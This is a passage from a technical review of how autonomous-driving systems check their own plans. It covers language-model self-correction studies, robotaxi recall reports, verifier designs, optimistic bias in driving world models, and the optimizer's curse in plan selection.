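|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning | 500 | 450 | 50 |
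| Misread scene | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

The true catch rate is 50%. Suppose an evaluator tests the check by planting errors, for example by replacing "decelerate" with "accelerate" in scenes that the model reads correctly. Every planted error is a planning error, so the measured catch rate is 90%. That figure is correct for planning errors, but the test doesn't cover misread scenes, which account for nine out of ten of the plans that get through.

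The check is already good at catching planning errors, so improving it there would help little. Catching every planning error would raise the share of unsafe plans caught from 50% to 55%, whereas catching half of the errors from misread scenes would raise it to 70%. A better planner can also lower the catch rate. If the number of planning errors fell by half, the check would catch 275 of 750 unsafe plans, or 37%, although slightly fewer unsafe plans would reach the road.

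Adding a second check of the same kind helps less than it seems to, because both checks tend to miss the same errors. Two independent checks that each catch 50% of unsafe plans would together catch 75%. But if 500 unsafe plans come from planning errors and 500 from misread scenes, a check that catches 90% of the first group and 10% of the second also catches 50% overall. Two such checks, independent within each group, would together catch 495 of the first group and 95 of the second, or 59% in total. If both checks fail on exactly the same plans, the total stays at 50%.

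### How well language models correct their own mistakes

A model that leaves its own mistake uncorrected may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continues. In the simplest example, a model whose answer already gave 1 + 1 as 3 stopped without correcting it, but corrected the same statement when it came from the user.

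Tsui defines the blind spot as follows:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Models can be much worse at recovering from an error in their own answer than from the same error made by a user. The relative drop in how often they reach the right answer is called the blind spot. It averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that weren't trained to reason at length, on tasks ranging from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics. With a blind spot that size, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error would reach it only 28.4% of the time after the same error in its own answer. Some commercial models had the problem too, including Claude Sonnet 4, with a blind spot of 41.4%.

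Most of this blind spot came from models not using knowledge they already had. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets that Tsui examined, the typical example contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

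These results come from planted errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented each one to the model as the user's. The models then caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have failed to use what they knew; the test can't distinguish the two. But this result is the most relevant to a misread scene, and it suggests that models have much more trouble recognizing their own errors than planted ones.

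Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found a similar difference after training. They inserted mistakes into 20% of a set of correct step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. They followed each mistake with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. Three small language models, with one to 1.5 billion parameters, learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the mistake. The researchers then gave them partial solutions ending in an error. Some errors were synthetic, and others came from the same base model after training only on correct solutions, so they were typical of the model's own mistakes.

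Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the synthetic errors in Sudoku but only 8% of the natural ones. For gemma-3 on multiplication, recognition fell from 83% to 20%. The best result was Qwen2.5's on multiplication, where recognition fell only from 100% to 78%, but correction fell from 99% to 40%. Sometimes the model wrote that it had made a mistake and then made the same mistake again.

For multiplication, Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 synthetic errors for each of 100 faulty solutions and found the model's exact error among them at least 95% of the time. Unfamiliar errors therefore don't explain these results. Context seems to make the difference, because a random wrong digit stands out from the calculation around it, whereas the model's own error fits well enough for the model to have generated it. For the same reason, a model that learns to repair randomly distorted driving paths may be worse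 at repairing its own bad plans. This concern may apply less to CF-VLA, which trains on its own mistakes.

### Models that do correct themselves

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found more self-correction than they had expected from earlier work. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of a solution to a maths problem. Another model then planted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the original model finished the solution without any hint that something was wrong. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

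| Model | Sold as a reasoning model | Correct without a planted error | Correct after a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | No | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | No | 87.7% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | Yes | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | No | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| R1 | Yes | 96.4% | 89.3% |

The three smallest models lost 78.1 percentage points on average, but R1 lost only 7.1. This fits Tsui's account, since reasoning models learn from text full of corrections. However, QwQ recovered in 66.4% of cases when it had written the opening itself and in only 24.0% when a different model had, so the skill can depend on familiar text. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

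Silver and colleagues warn that their planted errors may be unusually easy to spot. In one of their examples, LLaMA 3.3 continues with an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, then cites the problem's rate of 1.2 and corrects itself. It could do so because the problem's exact words and numbers were still available to it.

### What carries over to driving

The general mechanism should also apply to driving, because a driving VLA is a language model that continues from its own text. CF-VLA criticizes meta-actions it has just written, as the models in Tsui's harder condition did with their own text. Presenting a model's plan to it as another planner's might make the check stricter with little extra effort.

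The benefit of "Wait" may not carry over to driving. Every item in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so a prompt that makes models more likely to judge an answer wrong can hardly do harm there, but most driving plans are acceptable. The nearest equivalent in CF-VLA, forcing the word "Thinking:" after every plan, increased the model's trajectory error and moved its meta-actions further from the expert's.

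A more important difference is that a model solving a maths problem can reread a reliable text. A driving model has only images, which it must interpret before it can reason about them, and it uses the same encoder when it looks at them again. The recovery rates of R1 and similar models therefore apply best to poor planning in scenes that the model has read correctly, and are weak evidence about misread scenes.

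However, the car keeps receiving new images. A pedestrian who blends into a van at 25 metres may be obvious at 15, and the next plan can then be right. At 30 km/h the car covers those ten metres in 1.2 seconds, so the misreading has to end while there is still room to stop.

Planted errors can also work better in driving than in text when the error is visible. Wu and colleagues describe a driving model, trained only on good driving, that drifted until the car straddled the lane boundary. Its developers fixed this by shifting the camera position in the training images and teaching the model to steer back. The model can detect this error because moving the car changes the camera view, but it has no such sign when a pedestrian is missing from the features.

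### Wrong predictions on public roads

Recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describe errors of this kind in robotaxis. The reports don't state whether the software checked its own plans or included a driving VLA, so they are evidence of how cars misread scenes but can't be used to estimate how often a check fails.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision with an articulated bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. The car's software detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow down. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow, so the car braked too late and hit the bus from behind. Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles.

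A check that relied on this prediction would have simulated the bus moving away and approved the plan, even though the rear section was in full view and slowing down. A cruder check that used only the measured distance to the nearest object might have caught the error, because it would not have used the prediction about the front section.

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup hung at an angle, partly in the next lane, and the software predicted its motion wrongly. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, calls such encounters exceptionally rare and reports no injuries. The second collision is close to a real-life version of repeated sampling. The second car approached at a different moment,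 with its own sensors and view, but made the same error because it ran the same software.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a misprediction in the other direction. On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, a car was edging out of a driveway towards the path of an empty Zoox robotaxi. According to the report, at more than 40 mph the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would continue into the lane. If the car stopped instead, the robotaxi could follow its planned path into a collision it no longer had time to avoid. Because the prediction was confident, a check triggered by low confidence wouldn't have run.

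An imagined outcome can also contain a danger that doesn't exist, which leads to a false alarm instead of a miss like those above. In a document on an earlier Zoox recall, from March 2025, NHTSA quotes the company as saying its software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked unnecessarily hard, which increases the risk of a collision from behind.

In the most striking cases from 2026, several cars made the same error. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists five events on 19 April in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes the errors to failure to recognize the zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A self-check could have caught the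 planning error of entering a recognized zone, but it would have had nothing to check the plan against if the car never recognized the zone.

The problem continued after the first fix. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight similar incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes a few days later. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo then issued two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for problems with manual traffic control. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) explains that the traffic control problem involved cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, and puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488.

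Two other recalls from 2026 illustrate the difference between misreading a scene and responding badly to it. On 20 June, a Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene behind heavy smoke. The defect, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), is that the software may not detect such smoke. On 20 April, a Waymo car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A self-check would probably have missed the fire scene, but it would have a fair chance of catching the error with the flood, since the software had already identified the danger.

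### More independent checkers

The obvious remedy is a checker that shares less with the planner. DriveVer is a separate network. *VeriDrive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) uses fixed rules to check the examples from which a planner learns. *Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving VLA, CriticVLA, to criticize its own paths. None of these systems gives the checker a sensor that the planner lacks.

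| System | What is independent | What the planner and checker still share | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveVer | A separate network with its own training paths | Camera images, NAVSIM scenes and, for one planner, the encoder design | 0.1 to 0.9 points of PDMS |
| VeriDrive | Rules and scene annotations, during training only | Everything while driving, because no separate checker runs | Collision rate from 0.30 to 0.24%; PDMS from 92.12 to 93.40 |
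| CriticVLA | Extra trained parameters and 12.9 million labelled paths | Camera images and the main network | Completed routes from 70.6 to 73.33% |

#### A separate network

DriveVer helped DrivoR least of the four planners tested. DriveVer takes its visual encoder from DrivoR, so a shared view of the scene may be part of the reason. But DrivoR also had the least room to improve, and He and colleagues don't separate the two explanations.

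The gains came mainly from faster progress. On the planner AdaThinkDrive, the progress score rose from 84.4 to 87.3, while the time-to-collision score fell from 95.2 to 94.5 and the collision score from 98.4 to 98.2. The time-to-collision score fell slightly for all four planners. This happened because DriveVer's training counts any path that doesn't score above 94.8, the human average, as needing correction, so a safe but slow path is treated as faulty. A checker trained this way learns to flag low-scoring paths in general, and He and colleagues don't report how many unsafe plans DriveVer catches.

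#### Rules that check the training examples

VeriDrive addresses the risk that a teacher model invents reasons. In its training examples, a claim about another road user must match an annotated object in the scene, within one metre of the stated position. A program also uses the recorded movements of other road users to check whether an alternative path would involve a collision, leaving the road or running a red light. VeriDrive excludes from training any written example that contradicts the program's results.

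An ablation suggests that these tests are useful. Zhang and colleagues generated training examples with a weaker model and had a stronger model redo a quarter of them. The trained planner's collision rate on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives, was 0.340% when they chose that quarter at random and 0.247% when they chose examples that had failed the tests. The annotations don't depend on what the planner detects, so a pedestrian it tends to miss still appears in the training example, and the planner may learn to detect such pedestrians.

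On the road, however, the planner has only its usual inputs, without the rules and annotations. Zhang and colleagues tested what the trained planner writes under these conditions. In 95.5% of cases, the objects it referred to passed the validity test. That test can detect invented objects but not overlooked ones, which are more dangerous. The planner's judgments of alternative paths always agreed with the rules, but the paper doesn't report how many of those paths were unsafe, so this result doesn't show how often the planner catches unsafe paths either.

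The NAVSIM comparison may understate VeriDrive's gain. The score of 92.12 for AutoVLA, the planner that Zhang and colleagues retrained, comes from picking the best of its six paths after seeing their results, which a real car can't do.

#### A trained critic in the same network

CriticVLA first produces a rough path. The same network, with some added parameters, then marks each of six risks, including collisions, pedestrians and traffic lights, as true or false. It suggests a change of speed or direction and produces a new path. About two million of its training examples start from its own rough paths, and almost 11 million from correct reference paths that the researchers distorted. The labels come from the true positions of objects in a simulator, so they are right even where the network misreads the scene.

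The test was closed-loop and used Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short simulated routes. The gain of 2.7 percentage points is about six more completed routes. A version that revised its path without writing a criticism reached 71.06%, and one that wrote criticisms after training on the same data reached 72.27%. Adding the distorted paths to that training raised this to 73.33%. Synthetic errors therefore seem to help a little when added to a model's own errors, though differences of about one point are small for three runs of each version.

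Repeating the check soon stops helping. On 44 especially hard routes, the model completed 27 without revision, 32 after one revision, 33 after two and 31 after three. The drop from 33 to 31 is too small to prove that a third revision does harm, but there is no sign of steady improvement after the first.

Yang and colleagues also derive a minimum value for the revised path. In simplified notation:

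revised value ≥ β × best possible value + (1 − β) × first value − k × ρ

Here β is the share of the gap between the first path and the best possible path that the critic is guaranteed to close when the first path is in its training set. It is estimated at about 0.1. If the first path is worth 60 and the best 100, the revised path is worth at least 64, minus a penalty. The penalty grows with ρ, the distance between the first path and the nearest path in the critic's training set, and k is a constant.

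This guarantee doesn't cover misread scenes, because the distance ρ compares only paths, not scenes. A path straight ahead at constant speed is common in the training set, so its ρ is close to zero even when a pedestrian the network can't see is standing on it. The theorem assumes that the critic will improve such a path in any scene, but the critic can't do so when it and the plan rely on the same misreading.

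The results by task type are consistent with this limit. CriticVLA succeeded more often than SimLingo, an earlier driving VLA, at overtaking (76.30% against 57.04%) and merging (61.28% against 54.01%). In emergency braking, which depends on recognizing a hazard in time, both succeeded in 88.33% of cases. The two models differ in more than the critic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect on each task.

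## Imagined futures that end too safely

A self-check can also approve a dangerous plan when the model has read the scene correctly. At the crossing, the model detects the pedestrian but wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will stay on the kerb or that the car will stop in time. World models for driving tend to predict outcomes that are safer than what would really happen, and a likely cause is gaps in their training recordings.

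### Why recorded driving teaches safe endings

Survivorship bias is the error of learning only from cases that survived a danger. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes how it arises in driving. Crashes are rare, nobody can stage them in large numbers on public roads, and the drivers of the recording cars usually act in time to prevent a collision. Even when a recording contains a dangerous moment, the next few seconds nearly always end safely.

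In an invented example, a dataset contains 1,000 scenes in which a car approaches a pedestrian at the kerb. In 700 scenes the pedestrian waits and the driver carries on. In the other 300 the pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes. Because the driver carries on only when the pedestrian waits, a world model trained on this data learns to predict a waiting pedestrian whenever it is given a path in which the car carries on. If a planner then proposes to carry on in all 1,000 scenes, the model predicts no collisions, although 300 of the pedestrians would step out in front of the car. Ten times as many recordings of the same kind would not correct the error, because they would contain the same pattern.

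### Testing world models on real accidents

The Wisconsin researchers tested two openly released world models, Vista and GEM, which generate video from a camera image and a path for the car. They used 100 dashcam videos from MM-AU, a collection of accident recordings, all showing accidents that involved the car carrying the camera. They started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before each impact. The models received the image at that moment and the path the car actually took, but no information about how other road users would move. Each model generated one 25-frame video per start. The researchers labelled every generated video by hand as a collision or no collision, with the model names hidden and the videos in random order.

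When generation started half a second before impact, Vista showed the collision in 9 of the 100 scenes, GEM in 12, and the researchers' own neutral world model in 86. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 5 to 16%, 7 to 20% and 78 to 91%, so 100 scenes are enough to establish the difference. Hand labelling leaves room for judgement because generated video often blurs at the moment of contact. The paper doesn't report how often two people agreed on a label, but disagreements over a few videos couldn't explain a gap of more than 70 points.

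A more serious weakness is that the models were given the recorded path, which continues after the impact. They receive it as four positions, and at the study's rate of about six frames per second, the earliest is 0.8 seconds into the video. In the test that starts half a second before impact, all four positions therefore come from after the crash. An abrupt stop or sideways shove in the path could reveal the crash, and a model trained on accident videos could learn to use that clue. The researchers smoothed the paths, which would weaken the clue without removing it. A planner's proposed path contains no such clue, so the 86% may overstate how well the new model would do when it checks a plan.

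### How the crash disappears

The researchers also sorted the collision-free videos from the half-second test by how the crash was avoided:

- **The ego vehicle leaves its given path.** It slows down or stops before the conflict, for example.
- **Relative motion stops.** Both vehicles move at the same speed, so the gap never closes, or the video freezes or degrades.
- **The other road user deviates.** It changes speed or direction and gets out of the way.
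- **The other road user vanishes.** It fades out of the picture.

For both Vista and GEM, the most common of these was the ego vehicle leaving its path. This and stopped relative motion together accounted for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes. In one accident, the ego vehicle collided with a van that crossed in front of it. In Vista's prediction the van vanished, and in GEM's the ego vehicle stopped. In another accident, the ego vehicle ran into the vehicle ahead. In Vista's prediction the two stayed a constant distance apart, and in GEM's the vehicle ahead sped away.

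When the generated video departs from the given path, it shows the outcome of a different plan, which is especially damaging to a self-check. If the planner proposes to accelerate but the world model generates a car that brakes, the check uses the outcome of braking to approve the acceleration.

Optimism may not fully explain these departures. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) measured how far the motion in generated video strayed from the given path on 540 clips of ordinary driving. Vista's average deviation was 1.89, against 0.86 for their own model, ReSim. Real video scored 0.58 because the measurement isn't exact. Vista thus follows paths loosely even when nothing dangerous is on them, which may account for some of its missed collisions, though not for a van that vanishes. The frame rate may have made its path-following worse. Vista generates ten frames a second, so it would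 have treated 3.3 seconds of driving as two unless the Wisconsin researchers adjusted the timing of the path, which they don't mention.

Other kinds of world model have the same fault. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AD-R1*, had already described an "optimistic bias" in models that predict a three-dimensional grid of occupied space instead of video. Given a path towards a pedestrian, such a model might remove the pedestrian, and given a path across a lawn, it might turn the grass into asphalt. The researchers tested this on 450 clips with unsafe three-second paths. The supplement to *AD-R1* (2026) defines the main measure as follows, counting only grid cells close to the car's path:

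Failure overlap = cells occupied in both prediction and truth ÷ cells occupied in either

A model that predicts empty space where there is a wall scores low. Two existing models, DOME and I²-World, scored 14.2% and 21.4%, while the researchers' new model scored 45.9%. But the existing models also predicted the rest of the scene poorly, with overlaps of 21.0% and 30.9%, so their low scores partly reflect general inaccuracy on unfamiliar paths. The new model also had an advantage because the test clips were synthetic, like the crashes in its training data.

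The bias also occurs outside driving, though its strength varies widely. *MiraBench* (2026) had people judge whether world models for robots predicted success when the robot's action should have failed. They reviewed about 30 clips per model and found certain or possible bias in 83.3% of clips from DreamDojo-2B, 62.1% from Happy Horse and 3.4% (one clip) from Wan2.1-14B. Video generation alone therefore doesn't explain the high rates in the first two models.

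### Training on accidents

The neutral world model starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. The researchers trained it on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 show a crash and 1,745 show quiet driving before one. They repeated clips with turns five times, because most driving is straight. In the resulting mix, 41% of the samples show a crash.

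They changed the training loss too. An ordinary loss counts errors equally across the picture, so a pedestrian who fills 1% of it contributes only a small part of the total. The new loss multiplies the error at each location by a weight:

weight = 1 + q × a

Here a is higher inside the boxes around other road users and close to zero elsewhere, and q is 1 if the frame has boxes and 0 if it doesn't. The background keeps its normal weight, so the model still learns to generate the whole scene. But the published formula adds little weight inside the boxes, because the researchers scale a so that its squares add up to 1 over the whole clip. If boxes cover 1% of the clip evenly, the weight inside them is only about 1.04. Smaller boxes get a larger boost, which helps distant pedestrians most.

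The paper doesn't report how many collisions the model would predict without the accident videos or without the new loss. The researchers tested the loss only on a different task, in which they prescribed the movements of other road users and measured how closely the video followed them. The loss made the video follow those movements more closely, especially for pedestrians.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for the role of accident videos. The researchers trained Vista further on a mix that included real dashcam collisions, then compared it with the original. The original couldn't produce a collision even when they steered it towards one. In one published example, the original's video showed the other vehicle disappearing just before contact, while the retrained version's showed the crash. Both versions have the same design, so the difference must come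 from the extra training, although that also included ordinary driving. The researchers scored how well each video matched a description of a collision and didn't count collisions, so their results can't confirm the 86% figure.

#### What the accidents cost

A model trained on thousands of crashes might predict them everywhere. To test for this, the Wisconsin researchers used 50 uneventful clips from MM-AU, which have the same dashcam look as the accident clips. The new model imagined a collision in 8% of them (four clips), against 2% for Vista and GEM (one clip each). With so few clips, the new model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19%. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. The new model therefore doesn't treat all dashcam footage as an accident, but what an 8% false alarm rate would mean in traffic depends on how rare unsafe plans are. Its videos of ordinary driving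 were similar to or better than the other two models' in quality.

Uneventful clips are an easy test, however. Near misses are harder because they look dangerous but end safely, and the study doesn't measure false alarms on them separately. Every training video from MM-AU leads to an accident, so close encounters in them are usually followed by a crash. A model trained on such videos could learn the opposite bias and predict a collision whenever two road users come close. Recordings of near misses would help prevent this by showing how similar situations end without a crash.

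### A warning half a second before impact

A warning half a second before impact is very late. A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, half a second away from a stationary object still hits it at about 33 km/h. If the prediction and the brakes together take half a second to respond, the warning has to come about 1.4 seconds before the expected impact for the car to stop in time.

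The catch rates at one to two seconds before impact therefore matter more than the headline figure, but the paper shows them only as points on a graph. The researchers state that Vista's and GEM's catch rates rose as the impact came closer but stayed low at all four starting times. They give no number for the new model at the earlier starts, so the 86% can't be taken as its catch rate when there is still time to stop.

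A lower rate at two seconds wouldn't necessarily be a fault. A crash that is almost certain half a second ahead may still be avoidable at two seconds, because the other driver might brake. An accurate world model should show a collision in some of its videos and a safe outcome in others, but the neutral world model generates only one video per plan. If a plan has a 30% chance of ending in a crash, a single video from an accurate model would miss the danger 70% of the time, while at least one of ten independent videos would show it 97% of the time. The check would also need a rule for how many crashes in ten are too many.

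Generating more videos may not be enough when the model assigns the danger a very low probability. Seo and colleagues started their predictions 2.5 seconds before events such as a pedestrian stepping out or a collision. For each of five rare events, they generated 40 random videos with the retrained Vista and kept the one that best matched the event. These best matches were still less accurate than videos they had steered towards the event.

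The neutral world model is also too slow to check plans in a moving car. It takes about 23 seconds to generate one video on a workstation graphics card, so comparing two plans takes at least 46 seconds. For now, it can judge only recorded scenes.

### Whether better predictions lead to better choices

The Wisconsin researchers next used the imagined outcomes to choose between two plans. They picked 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Each planner had the better path in half of the scenes. The researchers applied the selection method described earlier, once with videos from Vista and once with videos from the neutral world model.

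The scoring function in this method lowers a plan's score if the video shows the car coming within half a metre of another road user. It also uses a video of the car continuing as before to decide whether to reward progress or slowing down. If the world model wrongly shows the car continuing safely, a dangerous plan avoids the penalty and also earns a reward for progress.

A second test used the research van and pedestrian dummy described earlier. In each of six trials, the researchers selected five frames before the dummy began to cross and five while it was crossing. The right choice was to do as the human driver had done, continuing before the crossing and braking during it.

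| Test | Vista | Neutral world model | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average PDMS in 200 disputed scenes | 0.637 | 0.783 | 0.959 |
| Right choice before the dummy crosses | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Right choice while the dummy crosses | 30% | 100% | 100% |

In each of these NAVSIM scenes, one path is good and the other nearly worthless, so we can estimate roughly how often each model chose well from its average score. By this estimate, Vista picked the better path in about 58 to 66% of scenes and the neutral world model in about 77 to 82%, compared with 50% by chance. The neutral world model is clearly better, but it still picks the failing path in about one scene in five. The researchers chose scenes where the planners disagreed sharply, so the gain over all of NAVSIM would be much smaller.

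In one frame with the dummy crossing, the neutral world model's videos scored 0.06 for continuing and 0.98 for braking. Vista's videos scored 0.75 for continuing and 0.59 for braking, so the system would have driven on. In Vista's video from one of the trials, the dummy stayed at a constant distance however far the van drove, as the vehicles ahead had in some of the accident scenes.

A system that always brakes would also get 100% during the crossing, but it would not get the new model's 90% before the crossing. The new model's three errors before the crossing all came in the last frame before the dummy moved, and all were to brake too early. The sample is small, though, because the 30 frames at each stage come from only six drives, and frames from the same drive look much alike. The van was also travelling at only two to four metres per second (7 to 14 km/h) in the frames from before the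 crossing. During the crossing, the driver was already slowing down, and the dummy had begun to enter the van's path. The trials therefore test whether a model responds to a crossing that has started, at speeds where stopping is easy.

### Other sources of imagined danger

#### Crashes in a simulator

Yang and colleagues got their examples of dangerous driving from CARLA, a simulator where cars can crash without hurting anyone. One simulated driver drove well, and another chose its steering and speed at random. They trained ReSim on 88,000 simulated clips and more than four million real ones. The model learns from the simulated clips how the view changes when the car takes a bad path, and the real clips keep its pictures realistic.

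They ran a test much like the Wisconsin one, on 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners failed. The scores are on the 0-to-100 scale:

| How the system chose | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Always the same planner | 47.7 or 47.2 |
| Vista | 59.2 |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
| ReSim without simulated driving | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 74.1 |
| Best possible | 94.2 |

ReSim beats Vista by 14.9 points, close to the neutral world model's 14.6-point advantage in the other study. Without any simulated driving, ReSim still leads by 10.5 points, which must come from other differences, such as a newer video generator, more real recordings or a different way of scoring the videos. The simulated dangerous driving adds the other 4.4 points. The two studies used different scenes and planners, so this split doesn't apply exactly to the other study, but some of the neutral world model's advantage over Vista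 may also have nothing to do with accidents. Vista did worse than averaging the two paths, which requires no world model.

#### Crashes edited into real recordings

Yan and colleagues edited recorded scenes so that the ego vehicle drives into something. They choose a target, such as another car, a wall or a point off the road, and bend the path gradually towards it:

new position = (1 − g) × position if the car carries on + g × position on a course to the target

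The value of g rises with the square of the elapsed time, so it is 0.25 halfway through and 1 at the end. The researchers then recalculate what the scene looks like from the new path. Everyone else moves exactly as in the recording, so a model can't learn from these examples how another driver would react or what happens after contact.

They also added a loss that penalizes the distance between the ego vehicle's predicted position and its given path. This directly targets the most common failure of Vista and GEM, in which the car swerves or stops on its own. With I²-World's design as the baseline, the edited crashes raised whole-scene overlap from 30.9% to 37.2%. The new loss and a component that emphasizes the area along the path together raised it to 40.2%.

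Adding more edited crashes to the training samples helped only up to a point. When their share rose from 10 to 20%, failure overlap rose from 38.1 to 45.9%. At 50%, failure overlap was almost the same, at 46.1%, but predictions of the whole scene were worse.

Yan and colleagues then gave the planner DiffusionDrive extra training, rewarding it according to the outcomes the world model imagined. With the optimistic I²-World, this training lowered the planner's PDMS from 88.1 to 85.3. With the corrected model and a more detailed reward, it raised the score to 89.8. Most of that gain came from faster progress and from staying on the road, while the collision rate fell only from 1.8% to 1.6%.

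#### Searching for the bad outcome

StressDream, the method of Seo and colleagues, leaves the world model unchanged and searches for the worst future it can plausibly generate. A video generator like Vista starts from random noise, and different noise produces a different future for the same path. StressDream works as follows:

1. The world model generates a video from random noise.
2. A vision-language model estimates how likely it is that the video shows a named event, such as a collision.
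3. The method adjusts the noise to make the event more likely, while keeping it statistically similar to ordinary random noise.
4. The world model generates a new video, and the process repeats, 20 times in the driving tests.

Without the restriction on the noise, the search can produce crashes that couldn't happen. In a simple simulation where the researchers knew every possible outcome, removing the restriction made the method predict many failures for safe paths. For driving, they report how well the videos match the intended event and how realistic they look, but not how often the search finds a crash for a safe plan. Anyone using StressDream to check plans would need to know that false alarm rate, because the method deliberately searches for failures.

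The search also can't find events that the world model can't generate, which is why it failed with the original Vista. It complements accident videos in training but can't replace them. Each video takes minutes to generate, and someone has to describe the danger in advance, so the search may still miss a hazard that nobody thought to name.

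## Picking the plan whose imagined outcome looks best

Even a world model with no bias towards safe endings would overrate many of the plans the car drives. The planner picks the plan whose imagined outcome scores highest, and a plan can score highest because it is good or because the model's error raised its score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. A firm that always chooses the investment with the highest estimated value can expect to get less than it estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased.

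### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose that all the candidate plans are equally good, and that the model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and spread (standard deviation) s. The scores then differ only because of the errors, so the winner is always the plan with the largest error. For two plans with errors a and b:

larger error = (a + b) ÷ 2 + |a − b| ÷ 2

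The first part averages zero. The difference a − b has a spread of 1.41s, and the average size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is about 0.80 times its spread. The size of the difference therefore averages 1.13s. Half of that is 0.56s, which is how much the model overrates the winner of two equal plans, on average. For more candidates, numerical calculation gives an average of 0.85s with three, 1.54s with 10 and 2.51s with 100.

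If the plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one is picked, but the inflated score matters if the check also requires a minimum score. For example, suppose every plan has a true value of 0.7, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the check approves anything above 0.8. A single plan passes by luck 16% of the time, but the best-scoring of ten passes 82% of the time, so adding candidates makes the check easier to pass without making any plan better.

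In practice, similar paths tend to have similar errors. If the correlation between any two errors is r, the winner's excess is √(1 − r) times the figures above, so with ten candidates and a correlation of 0.9 it falls from 1.54s to 0.49s. The error that all the candidates share doesn't affect which one wins, but it still raises or lowers every score. If the model wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, it overrates every plan that passes in front of the pedestrian, and comparing more such plans can't reveal the mistake.

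The excess also shrinks when some candidates are clearly better than others. In a published correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average excess in the winner's score | Best option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85s | 33% (by chance) |
| 1s | 0.54s | 73% |
| 2s | 0.21s | 92% |
| 3s | 0.07s | 98% |

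A planner is fairly safe when one plan is far better than the rest, and least reliable when the model's errors are as large as the real differences between the plans.

### Why unusual manoeuvres tend to win

So far we have assumed that the model is equally accurate for every plan. In reality it is less accurate for manoeuvres that are rare in its training data, and a larger spread of errors makes it more likely to score a plan far too high. In an invented example, braking is worth 0.8 and the model estimates this exactly. Swerving is worth 0.4, but the model's errors for swerves have a spread of 0.5. A single swerve scores higher than braking 21% of the time. If the planner compares ten different swerves with independent errors, at least one scores higher than braking 91% of the time.

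Good average accuracy doesn't prevent this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate, stable and calibrated on its data, yet the option it rates highest is worth nothing. Choosing the highest-rated option leads to one where the model is much less accurate than usual.

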